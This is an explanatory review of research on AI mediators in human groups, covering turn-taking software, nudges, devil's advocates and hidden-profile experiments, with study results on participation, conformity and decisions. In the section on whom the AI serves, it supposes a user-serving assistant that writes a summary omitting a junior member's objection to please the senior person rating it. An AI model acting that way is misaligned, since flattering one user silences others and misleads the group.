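# AI mediators in human groups: effects on who speaks and what groups decide

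## What AI mediators do, and the group problems they are meant to fix

An AI mediator is an AI system that acts between the members of a human group while they discuss or decide something. Most current mediators run on a language model, an AI system that has learned to produce text. They prompt quiet members, argue against majorities, summarise discussions and draft joint statements, in settings that range from workplace chats to citizens' assemblies. Human facilitators have long done similar work. For *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked up the fees of 316 US meeting facilitators and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. At these prices, most groups do without one. In 1993 Phillips and Phillips, whom Alsobay and colleagues quote, still held that a computer could not observe a group, stay aware of its feelings and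 intervene.

### Where an AI can enter a meeting

Suppose three senior employees and one junior have to decide in a written chat whom to promote to team leader. The seniors settle early on one candidate, but the junior has doubts. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 groups of four did this kind of task.

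An AI mediator can start managing a discussion before anyone has made an argument, by giving each member a turn to speak and keeping time. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), an AI ran group discussions about ethics, and participants liked the turn control and time-keeping. Some also found the pace too quick, and one wanted to allow partial interruptions during a turn.

The AI can prompt the junior if she stays silent, but the timing matters. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 read the chat after each new message and score three possible moves from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and an argument for another option. A nudge scored higher when somebody had contributed nothing, and an argument for another option scored higher when members agreed quickly without considering alternatives. The system sent the highest-scoring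 move only if it scored above 70 and nobody wrote anything in the meantime. Alsobay and colleagues used a cruder rule. Their facilitator, which ran on the older GPT-4o, wrote every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

Once the senior members agree, the AI can argue against their view. Lee and colleagues built a system that posted a counterargument every eight turns, usually as a question, because earlier research suggested that questions make people think harder than flat contradictions. In one version, the junior member could also privately send the AI an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own.

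Towards the end, the AI can summarise the discussion or draft a text for all four participants to sign. The best-known drafting system is Tessler and colleagues' Habermas Machine, which writes consensus statements on political questions over several rounds.

A facilitator is an AI that prompts members, asks questions, recaps or manages turns in a live discussion. A summariser condenses what members said, and a group statement expresses a position the members can jointly accept. Lee and colleagues sort earlier systems slightly differently, into moderation (enforcing rules and filtering harmful messages), facilitation, mediation (rewording messages to reduce friction, or building consensus) and debating. "AI mediator" in the wide sense covers all four categories.

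Researchers have studied some of these roles more than others. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 on language models in human decision-making and found 17 roles. The model collected opinions or built consensus in eleven of the papers, argued for an alternative in eight, and voiced or supported a minority opinion in only two.

The effect of the same move also depends on the AI's role in the meeting. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) distinguishes between a backstage tool, a visible co-host, and a host that runs the session. A recap that only the human chair sees is a quiet cue, but a recap from an AI host can become an official move that changes who has the floor.

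### Process and content

Alsobay and colleagues define a process intervention as one that adds structure to a discussion, such as an agenda, a time limit, or a rule about who speaks and in what order. A content intervention adds a judgement, a recommendation or new information. In a hiring discussion, for example, inviting a junior member to speak is a process intervention, while telling the senior members that their candidate has never led a team is a content intervention.

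Designers often try to limit a mediator to managing the discussion process by giving it instructions. One prompt in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), an experiment in which groups divided money among charities, included the instruction "You do not lead, persuade, or introduce ideas." The model was supposed to speak only when it saw a listed problem, such as one-word answers or drift off the topic. But the model was also instructed to help the group reach consensus, which is a preference about how the discussion should end.

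Summaries fall between process and content. Alsobay and colleagues count synthesis as process so long as the facilitator adds no judgement of its own. But they also asked their facilitator to keep a running tally of pros and cons, and deciding which remarks count as pros takes judgement. A devil's advocate, by contrast, works on content even if it knows nothing about the matter. The one that Córdova and colleagues built could not see the facts about the candidates, so it could argue only from the conversation.

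### Four ways in which groups go wrong

AI mediators are meant to fix problems that social psychologists described long before language models existed. The most obvious is unequal participation. For *How People Interact in Conferences* (1955), Bales watched groups of two to seven people at Harvard through one-way mirrors while they discussed an administrative problem in four 40-minute sessions. Observers coded every statement, question and gesture, some 15 to 20 a minute. Bales saw a "drift toward inequality of participation" and traced it to a small bias: a person who has just spoken is slightly more likely than not to go on. People who speak first and get a proposal accepted then make more proposals, until the group ranks its members by ability. The people whom members credited with the best ideas had usually talked the most. Bales's observations don't show whether having better ideas led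 them to talk more or talking more made their ideas seem better.

Groups also fail to pool what their members know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while each rival had four good, eight neutral and four bad. When every member read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. The four members still had all the information between them, but only 18% of these groups chose A. Psychologists call a task a hidden profile when members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

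Stasser and Titus attribute the failure to how facts enter a conversation. Any of the four members can mention a fact they all know, but only one can mention a private fact. Members also tend to recall and offer facts that support the candidate they already prefer. Discussion therefore strengthened their initial preferences. When the facts had been split to favour rival B, support for B rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% after it, even though the experimenters had told everyone that others might hold different information. It is unclear whether a language model can do better. The facilitator tested by Córdova and colleagues raised the share of correct group choices from 32.6% to 56.5%, whereas the one tested by Alsobay and colleagues drew out more facts without a significant change in decisions.

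A majority can pull people away from the right answer even when everyone can see it. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which a student sat among six to eight others and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working with the experimenter and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 rounds. People err on this task less than 1% of the time when alone, but the 123 students who faced a unanimous group gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices. A single opponent had little effect (3.6% errors), but two raised the error rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, and larger majorities added little.

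In Asch's experiments, students erred only a quarter as often when one other person in the room gave the correct answer as when they faced the majority alone. Errors also fell, to 9%, when the dissenter chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's. If the ally joined the majority after the first six rounds, students then yielded about as often as if they had been alone from the start. The idea of an AI devil's advocate rests on this effect of having an ally, but Asch's ally was a person who shared the risk of standing out, so his experiments cannot show that a machine's dissent has the same effect.

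This kind of conformity has persisted since the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the test with 210 people at the University of Bern and found a 33% error rate, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. On political questions, where no answer is correct, 38% of responses conformed. An earlier meta-analysis by Bond and Smith, covering 44 close replications, put the average error rate at 25%. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* defends a more cheerful reading of the same numbers, which is that people contradicted a unanimous group about two thirds of the time. A quarter of Asch's students never conformed.

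Some of the students who yielded told Asch afterwards that they had thought the majority was right. Many others had suspected that an optical illusion was at work, or that the others were just following the first speaker, but had gone along anyway. This is outward compliance, which means agreeing in public but not in private, and the French psychologist Serge Moscovici made it part of a theory. He argued that people facing a majority compare their answer with everyone else's and may give way without looking at the question again. A persistent minority makes them re-examine the question, so it changes their private views more than their public ones.

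Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, tested this on 46 women students in Paris. Each looked at blue slides beside a confederate who called every slide green. Some students had read that 82% of earlier viewers agreed with her, and others that only 18% did. In public, "green" answers rose by only about 5%, whichever figure the students had read. In private, they also noted the colour of the afterimage they saw on a white screen, which is usually yellow-orange after blue and red-purple after green. The afterimages shifted towards red-purple among students who thought the confederate was in the minority, and more so after she left the room, but not among those who thought she was in the majority.

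The paper called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established", and the experiment's two main conditions had 18 students each. There was so little public yielding that the experiment is mainly evidence about the minority half of the theory. Asch's interviews are better evidence of compliance without belief. Because of them, a unanimous vote in the promotion meeting is hard to interpret, since the junior may have been persuaded or may have given up.

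### What experimenters measure

Four outcomes correspond to these problems.

| Outcome | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Participation equality | How evenly members share speaking time, turns or contributions | Counts from the transcript or recording |
| Conformity | A member's stated view moves towards the majority's, with or without a change of private belief | Answers in front of the group, set against answers in private |
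| Survival of minority views | An opinion that fewer members hold than oppose still appears in the discussion, the summary or the final text | Members' first positions, set against what the group produces |
| Decision quality | The group picks the option that its members' combined information favours | Share of correct choices in a task with a known best option |

"Minority" here refers to how many people hold an opinion, not to ethnicity or gender, and Lee and colleagues use it the same way. Decision quality is the hardest of the four outcomes to apply to real meetings, because a decision such as whom to promote has no correct answer to check against. A group can also do well on one outcome and badly on another. In Asch's experiment everyone spoke exactly once in each round, so participation was equal, but conformity was still high.

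The usual measure of participation equality is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when all members contribute the same amount and rises as fewer people do more of the talking. It equals the sum of the differences between every pair of members, divided by the number of members times their total contribution. If the four people in the promotion meeting speak for 20, 10, 6 and 4 minutes, the six differences are 10, 14, 16, 4, 6 and 2, which add up to 52, and the coefficient is 52 / (4 × 40) = 0.325. If a facilitator evens the meeting out to 14, 10, 9 and 7 minutes, the differences add up to 22 and the coefficient falls to about 0.14.

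In a small group, the coefficient cannot reach 1. If one of the four members did all the talking, it would be 0.75. Some researchers therefore multiply it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of members. *What metrics of participation balance predict outcomes of collaborative learning* (2024) describes this correction, which changes the two values to 0.43 and 0.18. Results are therefore not directly comparable between studies that use different versions of the coefficient, or between studies that count turns and those that count minutes.

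No accepted threshold separates a normal imbalance from a harmful one. *How unequal is unequal?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a tool used by Strauß and Rummel that shows group members how much each of them contributes and sends prompts once the coefficient reaches 0.50. The first promotion meeting would not have triggered a prompt, although one person spoke for half the time. The coefficient is also the same whether the junior speaks for 4 minutes or 20, as long as the same set of speaking times is shared among the group. Hu and colleagues add that silent members may be listening attentively, and that a conversation with evenly shared turns can still include rudeness and commands.

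Felt inclusion, the extent to which members say they were heard, needs to be measured separately from how equally they participate. In *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015), a study of public deliberation, participants' ratings of equality roughly followed the measured coefficients. With AI facilitators, perceived and measured equality may differ. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) summarizes recent experiments as showing an "illusion of inclusion", in which people prefer having the AI present even though participation becomes no more equal.

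### Whom the AI serves

Most AI assistants are user-serving. They answer one person at a time, and developers train them partly on whether that person likes the answer. Chappidi and colleagues list this role as the "user aligner", which fits its output to one user's preferences. If the most senior person in the promotion meeting asks such an assistant for a summary that will help close the discussion, the pleasing answer leaves out the junior's objection, because the senior person is the one rating it. A group-serving AI would aim at what is good for all four members and for how they decide, even when the person typing wants something else.

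## Sharing out speaking time

An AI that serves a whole group can start by giving everyone a fair chance to speak. Software can do much of this with fixed rules and no language model. Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform, a well-documented example, runs video discussions for groups of about 8 to 15 people without a human moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025. Almost 8,000 of them, in 32 countries, took part in a single December 2022 event about bullying in virtual reality.

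The designers built the platform for Deliberative Polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and the organisers survey them again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had a proper chance to consider the issue, so the groups do not have to agree on anything. Holding these polls face to face is expensive because organisers have to pay for travel and a venue and train moderators to stay neutral.

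### How the automated moderator works

The software mutes everyone by default. A participant who wants to talk clicks a button, and if nobody else is talking, the microphone opens and a 45-second countdown begins. Anyone who clicks during that turn joins a queue that the whole group can see. When a turn ends, the next person in the queue speaks, and the previous speaker can rejoin only at the back. For urgent matters, such as a sound problem, a participant can interrupt for 15 seconds. This pauses the speaker's countdown, and the person who interrupted must wait 15 seconds before interrupting again.

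The queue removes the small advantage that Bales observed for the most recent speaker, but only when somebody else is waiting. Otherwise, the same person can take one turn after another. The designers also considered a weighted queue, which takes into account more than who clicked first. It was slightly more equitable, but they preferred the plain queue because participants could see how it worked.

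Members can end discussion of a proposal early, but the software limits how long it can run. A room usually discusses three to six proposals, and the screen shows arguments for and against the current one. The organiser gives each proposal a share of the time, and the software recalculates the shares whenever a new proposal comes up. Any member can click "Move On" to start a private poll, and the group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree, with at least two votes in favour. If a room has 40 minutes for four proposals of equal weight, the first gets 10 minutes. After 9 minutes, and again after 10, the software asks whether the group has covered all the arguments. After 12 minutes it closes the queue, lets those already waiting speak, and starts the next proposal. The remaining three then share about 28 minutes.

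A member who has been silent for a set time, typically 180 seconds, receives a nudge, which is a pop-up message such as "What are your thoughts on the proposal being discussed?" Some nudges quote the listed argument that the group has discussed least. Only the recipient sees the nudge, whereas a human moderator usually has to prompt a quiet person in front of everyone.

Three minutes is a short time for one person to go without speaking in a group of this size. If ten people took full 45-second turns in strict rotation, each would wait 6 minutes and 45 seconds between turns. The nudge can therefore reach people who are speaking roughly as much as everyone else, unless they have already joined the queue.

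Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy calls the system an "automated moderator" in *Online Deliberation Platform*, but it consists mostly of timers and counters. AI transcribes the speech, scores remarks for toxicity and estimates which arguments the group has neglected. If a remark scores as toxic, the software alerts a human supervisor, who decides whether to act. The platform does not summarise the discussion, correct false statements or take positions. Gelauff and colleagues limited it this way because they want groups to run their own discussions rather than defer to a moderator. Nearly everything it does is a process intervention. The nudges that quote an argument come closest to intervening in content, although the organisers vet those arguments beforehand.

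### What nudges change

Since 2022, the platform has randomly withheld a share of its nudges, typically 15%, so that researchers can compare how members behave with and without a nudge. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,368 English-language rooms from July 2022 to March 2024. Members asked to speak within 30 seconds after 10.4% of the 27,899 nudges they received. They did so in 6.4% of the 5,222 cases where the software withheld a nudge. This is a relative increase of 65%, but only about one extra request for every 25 nudges.

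People responded most often to the first nudge, around 15% of the time. By the fourth, they responded about as often as when the software withheld a nudge. People who receive a fourth nudge have often ignored the earlier ones, so part of the decline is probably because the people still being nudged were less likely to respond in the first place.

Because the analysis stops after 30 seconds, it cannot show whether a nudge adds a contribution or only brings forward one that the member would have made later. It also does not show whether speaking time became more equal over a whole discussion. Researchers may be able to find out by comparing earlier discussions with those from February 2025 to February 2026, when a software fault caused the platform to log nudges as shown without displaying them. Gelauff and colleagues disclosed the fault in their 2026 chapter. However, the topics and participants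 also changed between the two periods.

In the 2024 analysis, Gelauff and colleagues also checked whether nudged members made worse contributions. GPT-4 rated remarks from 1 to 5 on whether they gave examples, introduced new ideas, built on what others had said, and raised points likely to improve the discussion. Remarks that followed a nudge scored between 0.03 and 0.07 points higher than remarks that followed a withheld nudge, a negligible difference. They also compared 607 people's nudged remarks with the same people's other remarks. The average differences were at most 0.022 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

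The strength of this evidence depends on the ratings. Eight research assistants scored a sample of 30 statements, and their agreement was weak on two criteria and moderate on the other two. GPT-4's scores were usually closer to the average human score than a single assistant's were, but the average of three assistants was closer still. The analysis also left out remarks shorter than 100 characters, so a nudged member who only said "I agree with that" would not have lowered the score.

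### Earlier chatbots for text chat

In a text chat everyone can type at once, but some people still write much more than others. Researchers were building chatbots to address this before today's language models. *Moderator Chatbot for Deliberative Discussion* (Kim, Eun and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier one that prompted quiet members and summarised opinions. Members of the groups that used it contributed more evenly. The 2021 paper's own chatbot, DebateBot, ran on the messaging app Telegram and followed fixed rules. It asked members by name for their opinion if they had not given one. Later it counted everyone's words and asked whoever had written least to give further reasons.

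Kim and colleagues tested it on 64 people in 12 groups, who discussed two ethical dilemmas. In one, a self-driving car with failed brakes must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its driver. Half the groups received prompts. Independently, half had a structured discussion, in which members wrote down their reasons and shared them in turn before talking freely.

The prompts made contributions more even. In unstructured groups, the standard deviation of how much each member wrote per second was 0.142 without prompts and 0.077 with them. In structured groups, it was 0.126 and 0.069. The total amount of text did not differ significantly, so the prompts seem to have redistributed the conversation without adding to it. In the charity-allocation experiment, however, a language-model facilitator did not reduce inequality of participation, even though it used a more capable model.

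Kim and colleagues also asked members for their own opinions after each discussion. In groups with both prompts and structure, 94% of these opinions matched the group's decision, compared with 63% in groups with neither. Members who had only gone along with the majority in public should have matched less often, so the result suggests that groups with both features reached more genuine agreement. But there were only three groups in each condition, and one of the groups with both features had been unanimous from the start.

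### Comparisons with human moderators

The first comparison between the Stanford platform and human moderators used two separate events. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) found that a Japanese poll on the platform performed about as well as an earlier face-to-face poll on a very similar topic. It also reported preliminary evidence that men and women participated more equally on the platform. Earlier research gave reasons to expect the opposite. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* cites claims that women say less than men online, and several face-to-face studies in which women spoke as much as men or more. But because different people attended the two Japanese events, the software may not explain the difference in participation between them.

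A Finnish experiment avoided this problem by assigning people at random. *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024) describes a "citizens' parliament" of 671 people that met in November 2023. Two hundred met in a Helsinki hotel with human moderators, 234 met on Zoom with human moderators from the same team, and 237 used the Stanford platform. All of them discussed the same four citizens' initiatives on drugs and fuel taxes, in groups of about ten, over one weekend. The organisers told the human moderators to intervene only if the conversation stalled, somebody dominated or said nothing, or members became disrespectful.

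Across all 671 people, average support for legalising cannabis rose from 4.1 to 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, while support for limiting fuel prices fell from 7.3 to 6.1. Gelauff and colleagues report in their 2026 chapter that the shifts were similar in all three settings, as Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues had hypothesised in *Good deliberation regardless of mode*.

They also expected people to learn the same amount in each setting. Across the whole experiment, the share of correct answers to eight factual questions rose from 30% to 56%, but the official Finnish report does not break this figure down by setting. It also gives no speaking times, so it provides no way to compare how evenly the automated and human moderators shared out the conversation.

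Satisfaction did differ, with 95% of those who met face to face very or fairly satisfied, compared with 93% on Zoom and 83% on the Stanford platform. Zoom groups had a human moderator and were only two percentage points below the face-to-face groups, so most of the Stanford platform's gap probably comes from the platform itself rather than from meeting online. People may have missed a human moderator, disliked the 45-second limit or struggled with unfamiliar software, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Grönlund and colleagues also report that participants with the automated moderator generally gave the lowest ratings on the other survey questions, though ratings were very positive in all three settings.

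The similar shifts in opinion are limited evidence for the automated moderator, because everyone had the same briefing materials and a chance to question the experts. If these caused most of the change, opinions would have moved about as much with a good moderator, a poor one or none. A second randomised trial, in Nepal in May 2025, used audio-only discussions on the platform and mostly confirmed the Finnish findings. It took place during the year when the software fault hid the nudges, so they cannot have contributed to the result.

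*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) examines whether a discussion on the platform can still affect voters a year later. In 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy there, while 661 others only answered the surveys. Republicans who took part in the discussions moved substantially towards Democrats on climate action. In October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, the researchers asked both groups which party should control Congress and how much particular issues mattered to their vote.

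The more climate mattered to participants' votes, the more likely they were to want a Democratic Congress. In the comparison group, the importance of climate made hardly any difference. Crime, which had not been on the agenda, was linked to party preference equally strongly in both groups. The researchers conclude that deliberation led people to connect their views on an issue with their vote, rather than simply making them favour the Democrats. Participants who rated climate as unimportant were 23% less likely to support Democratic control than similar people in the comparison group.

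The survey measured the importance of climate after the discussions, which weakens this analysis. Taking part may have changed who considered the issue important, so the people compared at each level of importance may not have been alike to begin with. The survey also recorded which party people wanted in control of Congress, not how they voted. The comparison group had no briefing materials, experts or discussions, so the study tests the whole programme rather than the automated moderator alone.

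*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* also reports that participants rate the platform at least as highly as events with human moderators. The Finnish experiment found lower satisfaction with the platform, and its result is more reliable because it used random assignment.

### What equal airtime leaves out

The Finnish participants gave an average of 9.3 out of 10 to the statement that they had enough turns to speak, but only 7.1 to the statement that they had an important role in their group. Some of the gap may be due to modesty, but people can also have plenty of time to speak and still have little influence on what others think.

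Studies of deliberation rarely measure this kind of influence. As *Beyond Polarization* (2026) notes, they typically track changes in a group's average opinion or in how widely its opinions vary. An average can rise by one point because members persuaded each other, or because one member persuaded all the rest. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know each member's opinion before and after the discussion, and who argued for what.

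Equal speaking time also does not ensure that anyone responds to what a member says. A strict queue may even make responding harder. If four people are already waiting, a reply can come three minutes late, after four other remarks, when the conversation may have moved on. The GPT-4 ratings do not show whether others took up a remark, because the model judged whether it was likely to improve the discussion using only the transcript up to that point.

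Some silent members have nothing to add, or have already heard someone else make their point. A timer treats them the same as people who want to speak but feel too shy. On the Stanford platform, members can ignore the nudge without anyone noticing, and about nine in ten nudges produced no request to speak within 30 seconds. DebateBot put members under more pressure by naming them in front of the group, but it accepted any reply, even "zzz", so they could respond without contributing anything.

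Gelauff and colleagues (2024) found that people who spoke more often also received slightly higher quality ratings, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. This fits the idea that some quiet members have less to contribute, but the relationship is weak. In a hidden-profile task like Stasser and Titus's, the quietest member may hold a fact that nobody else has. A timer can detect only that this person has been silent, but a language model that follows the discussion can ask for the missing information.

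## Drawing out information that only some members hold

A language model can ask a member for missing information only if it can work out that something is missing. Alsobay and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested how well a model does this when it has none of the facts itself. They recruited 1,475 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and formed 281 groups with five decision makers each. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose which of three invented cities should host a sporting event similar to the Olympics.

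### The three-city task

The researchers wrote ten facts about each city. Some were good (friendly residents), some bad (high humidity) and some neutral (a hub for biotech companies). Each member read only 14 or 15 of the 30 facts. Some facts went to everyone, some to several members, and the rest to one person each. The software blocked copying and pasting, so members had to decide which facts were worth typing out.

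A simple score for each city is its number of good facts minus its number of bad facts. The table shows the scores for all 30 facts and for each member's own list. Members used colours as nicknames.

| Facts counted | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue's list | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Green's list | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Orange's list | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Pink's list | 1 | 3 | 2 |
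| Red's list | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A group that pooled all its facts would choose Eldoron by 6 points to 2. But Myloria scores highest on the facts each member starts with, so if they voted before talking, they would probably all choose the wrong city. The facts a member hasn't read would add 4 or 5 points to Eldoron and take 1 from Myloria, so sharing facts should change people's minds, as long as they add up the points.

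The researchers gave 70 groups no help. Another 71 saw a single message at the start, telling them that people might have different information and should share all of it. In 70 groups a sixth person acted as facilitator, and in the remaining 70 GPT-4o did. The core instructions for both the human and AI facilitators were to make sure everyone shared what they knew, then keep track of the pros and cons. Neither saw any facts about the cities. The human facilitators were untrained Prolific participants, so the experiment does not show how the AI compares with a professional.

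### More facts from more people

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, a gap of about 0.6 times the typical spread between groups (effect size 0.61). They mentioned about 2.5 more facts than groups with a human facilitator and 1.6 more than groups that saw the message. Neither the human facilitator nor the message significantly increased the number of facts compared with no help.

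The AI-facilitated groups shared more facts without writing more messages. At least part of the gain may have come from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing new. In 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, every member added at least one new fact, compared with 39% of groups without help. The most active member of each group did not add significantly more facts than usual.

The AI may have achieved this by calling on people directly. On average, 68% of its messages in a discussion addressed a member by name, compared with 25% of a human facilitator's. It named someone at least once in every group, while almost a quarter of the human facilitators never did. Some members thought this was a good way to get quiet people talking, but one said it "made me feel a bit pressured". The human facilitators may have done it less because they were strangers who had volunteered to facilitate for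 ten minutes and were reluctant to put pressure on anyone.

The AI also wrote more than the human facilitators, adding about 550 words to a ten-minute chat. It sent about 7 messages per discussion, averaging 79 words, while human facilitators sent 9 messages averaging 9 words. Members rated the AI better than the human facilitators at drawing out information and summarising, but also more distracting, and some felt rushed. They rated the workload and their own group about the same in all four conditions.

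### Why the extra facts did not help

Only 23% of the AI-facilitated groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the groups without help. The differences between the four conditions were not statistically significant, so this is not good evidence that the AI made decisions worse. A large improvement is also unlikely, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better.

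To find out where the groups went wrong, Alsobay and colleagues calculated which city each group would have chosen if it had simply added up the good and bad facts its members had mentioned.

| Condition | Every member added a new fact | Group chose Eldoron | Group would have chosen Eldoron by adding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| One-time message | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
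| GPT-4o facilitator | 61% | 23% | 63% |

The last column shows that the AI's extra facts rarely changed which city the shared information favored. Even without help, 60% of groups mentioned enough facts to rank Eldoron first, and the AI raised this only to 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most failures to choose Eldoron came after groups had shared enough facts to identify it as the best choice. At least 40% of the AI-facilitated groups had the information they needed and still chose another city.

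They seem to have given more weight to facts about Myloria. Across all the groups, each extra point for Eldoron was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of choosing it over Myloria, and each extra point for Myloria with roughly half the odds. If a group's facts add up to 4 points for Eldoron, 3 for Myloria and none for Cragnio, Eldoron is ahead, but by these estimates the group is still almost twice as likely to choose Myloria. These estimates are correlations, so they do not prove that the weighting caused the decisions.

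People's first preferences are a plausible explanation. Everyone began with a list that favoured Myloria, and earlier experiments found that people discount facts that contradict their initial choice. People also find a fact more convincing when somebody else can confirm it, and nobody else can confirm a fact that only one member has read. The AI asked for facts and organised them, but it was not instructed to make members reconsider their first choice. The title of a 1996 paper by Alan Dennis, "You can lead a group to information, but you can't make it think", describes the same problem.

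Some groups may also have had good reasons to choose Myloria. The researchers did not tell them to weigh every fact equally. When the researchers asked 119 other people to rate the facts, most ratings were as intended, but some supposedly neutral facts came across as positive, and 17% of raters considered past complaints about noise a dealbreaker. A group that cared a lot about noise could reasonably reach a different answer from the one the scoring rule gave. Members also had little incentive to work out the intended answer, because they received $3.75 whatever they chose.

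Differences in judgement probably do not explain the whole result, though. Alsobay and colleagues cite a review of 24 hidden-profile studies, in which groups chose the intended option far more often when everyone had all the facts from the start. Their own experiment had no fully informed groups, so it cannot show how many people would have preferred Eldoron after reading all the facts.

### AI that supplies the facts itself

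One way to avoid the problem is to give the AI all the information. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, with 215 students in 81 teams in Germany. The teams met face to face and had up to 30 minutes to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Members had memorised different parts of this information beforehand.

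Some teams of three worked without AI. Others could type questions to Alex, a GPT-3.5 chatbot that had the complete list of points about every candidate. In a third condition, two people worked with a version of Alex that had only the information a third member would have received. The researchers told these teams that the chatbot had relevant information, but not how much.

With the fully informed chatbot, 68% of teams chose Gamma, compared with 28% without AI, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The partly informed chatbot made no difference, at 29%. Without AI, teams mentioned 39% of the points that only one member (or the chatbot) had. They mentioned 58% with the partly informed chatbot and 79% with the fully informed one. As in the three-city experiment, a moderate increase in shared information was not enough to improve decisions.

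The fully informed chatbot also recommended Gamma, and about 79% of its teams followed that advice, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from hearing the facts rather than being told the answer. The partly informed chatbot recommended one of the weaker candidates, and only 41% of its teams followed it. Most of the teams that rejected this advice chose a candidate that at least one member had preferred from the start, usually also a weaker one.

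Zercher and colleagues suggest that trust partly explains the results. At least one member could confirm each fact the fully informed AI had. The partly informed AI had facts that no member had seen, and members trusted it less. They questioned its answers more often and discussed its information at length, but did not make better decisions. These teams also had one fewer person, which complicates the comparison.

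A fully informed chatbot is useful when an organisation has already collected the relevant information, for example in job applicants' files. It helps less when the information is only in people's heads, the situation hidden-profile tasks are meant to imitate. In the experiment, the chatbot could have made the right choice on its own, and about a third of the teams did worse than they would have by following it.

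An AI can also look for facts that nobody in the group has. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) tested an AI called Scout on groups of four or five baseball fans predicting that evening's games. Scout followed their chat, searched the web when it detected a gap in their information, and posted what it found with the source. It wrote 18% of the messages in its groups, and the human members wrote as much as they did without it.

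The groups correctly predicted 76.4% of winners with Scout and 60.0% without it. That difference is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.050), but error fell more clearly, by 25%, on a more sensitive measure that also counted how far off each forecast was. Scout did not help the groups predict whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' figure. They were right 41.2% of the time with it and 44.9% without it.

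Schumann and colleagues suspect that extra facts help only people who already know how to use them, and that these fans were mostly guessing about run totals. This is plausible, but the difference in Scout's effect between the two kinds of question was not quite statistically significant. Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, which makes the chat platform and the AI, so an independent replication would be valuable.

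Choosing which facts to post can sway a group even if every fact is correct. When members discussing a game between San Francisco and Boston doubted San Francisco's pitcher, Scout posted evidence that he had been playing well. The group moved towards San Francisco but still narrowly favoured Boston, which won by two runs. The shift made the group's forecast of the margin more accurate, even though the evidence had favoured the losing team.

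An AI that supplies content does not always improve a team's work either. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, found that individuals with AI did as well on product-development problems as teams without it. But teams with AI did not do significantly better than teams without it, according to Córdova and colleagues. The problems had no single correct answer, and the AI was not there to facilitate discussion.

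### A facilitator that improved decisions

Córdova and colleagues' own experiment is the best evidence that an AI can improve a group's decision without having the facts. In a text chat, 138 groups of three chose a candidate for a university post. A third of the groups had no AI, a third had a GPT-5 facilitator that wrote to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a private GPT-5 facilitator. With each kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 15 of 46 without one. Chance would not easily explain the contrast with the Microsoft result, so differences between the experiments probably matter.

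GPT-5 may have improved decisions by drawing out the right facts, but the evidence is mixed. Groups mentioned an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate without AI, 1.9 with private facilitators and 2.3 with a shared one. Only the increase with a shared facilitator was significant, yet both kinds of facilitator improved decisions equally. The AI did not make participation more equal, as the Gini coefficient for words written was about 0.19 in all three conditions.

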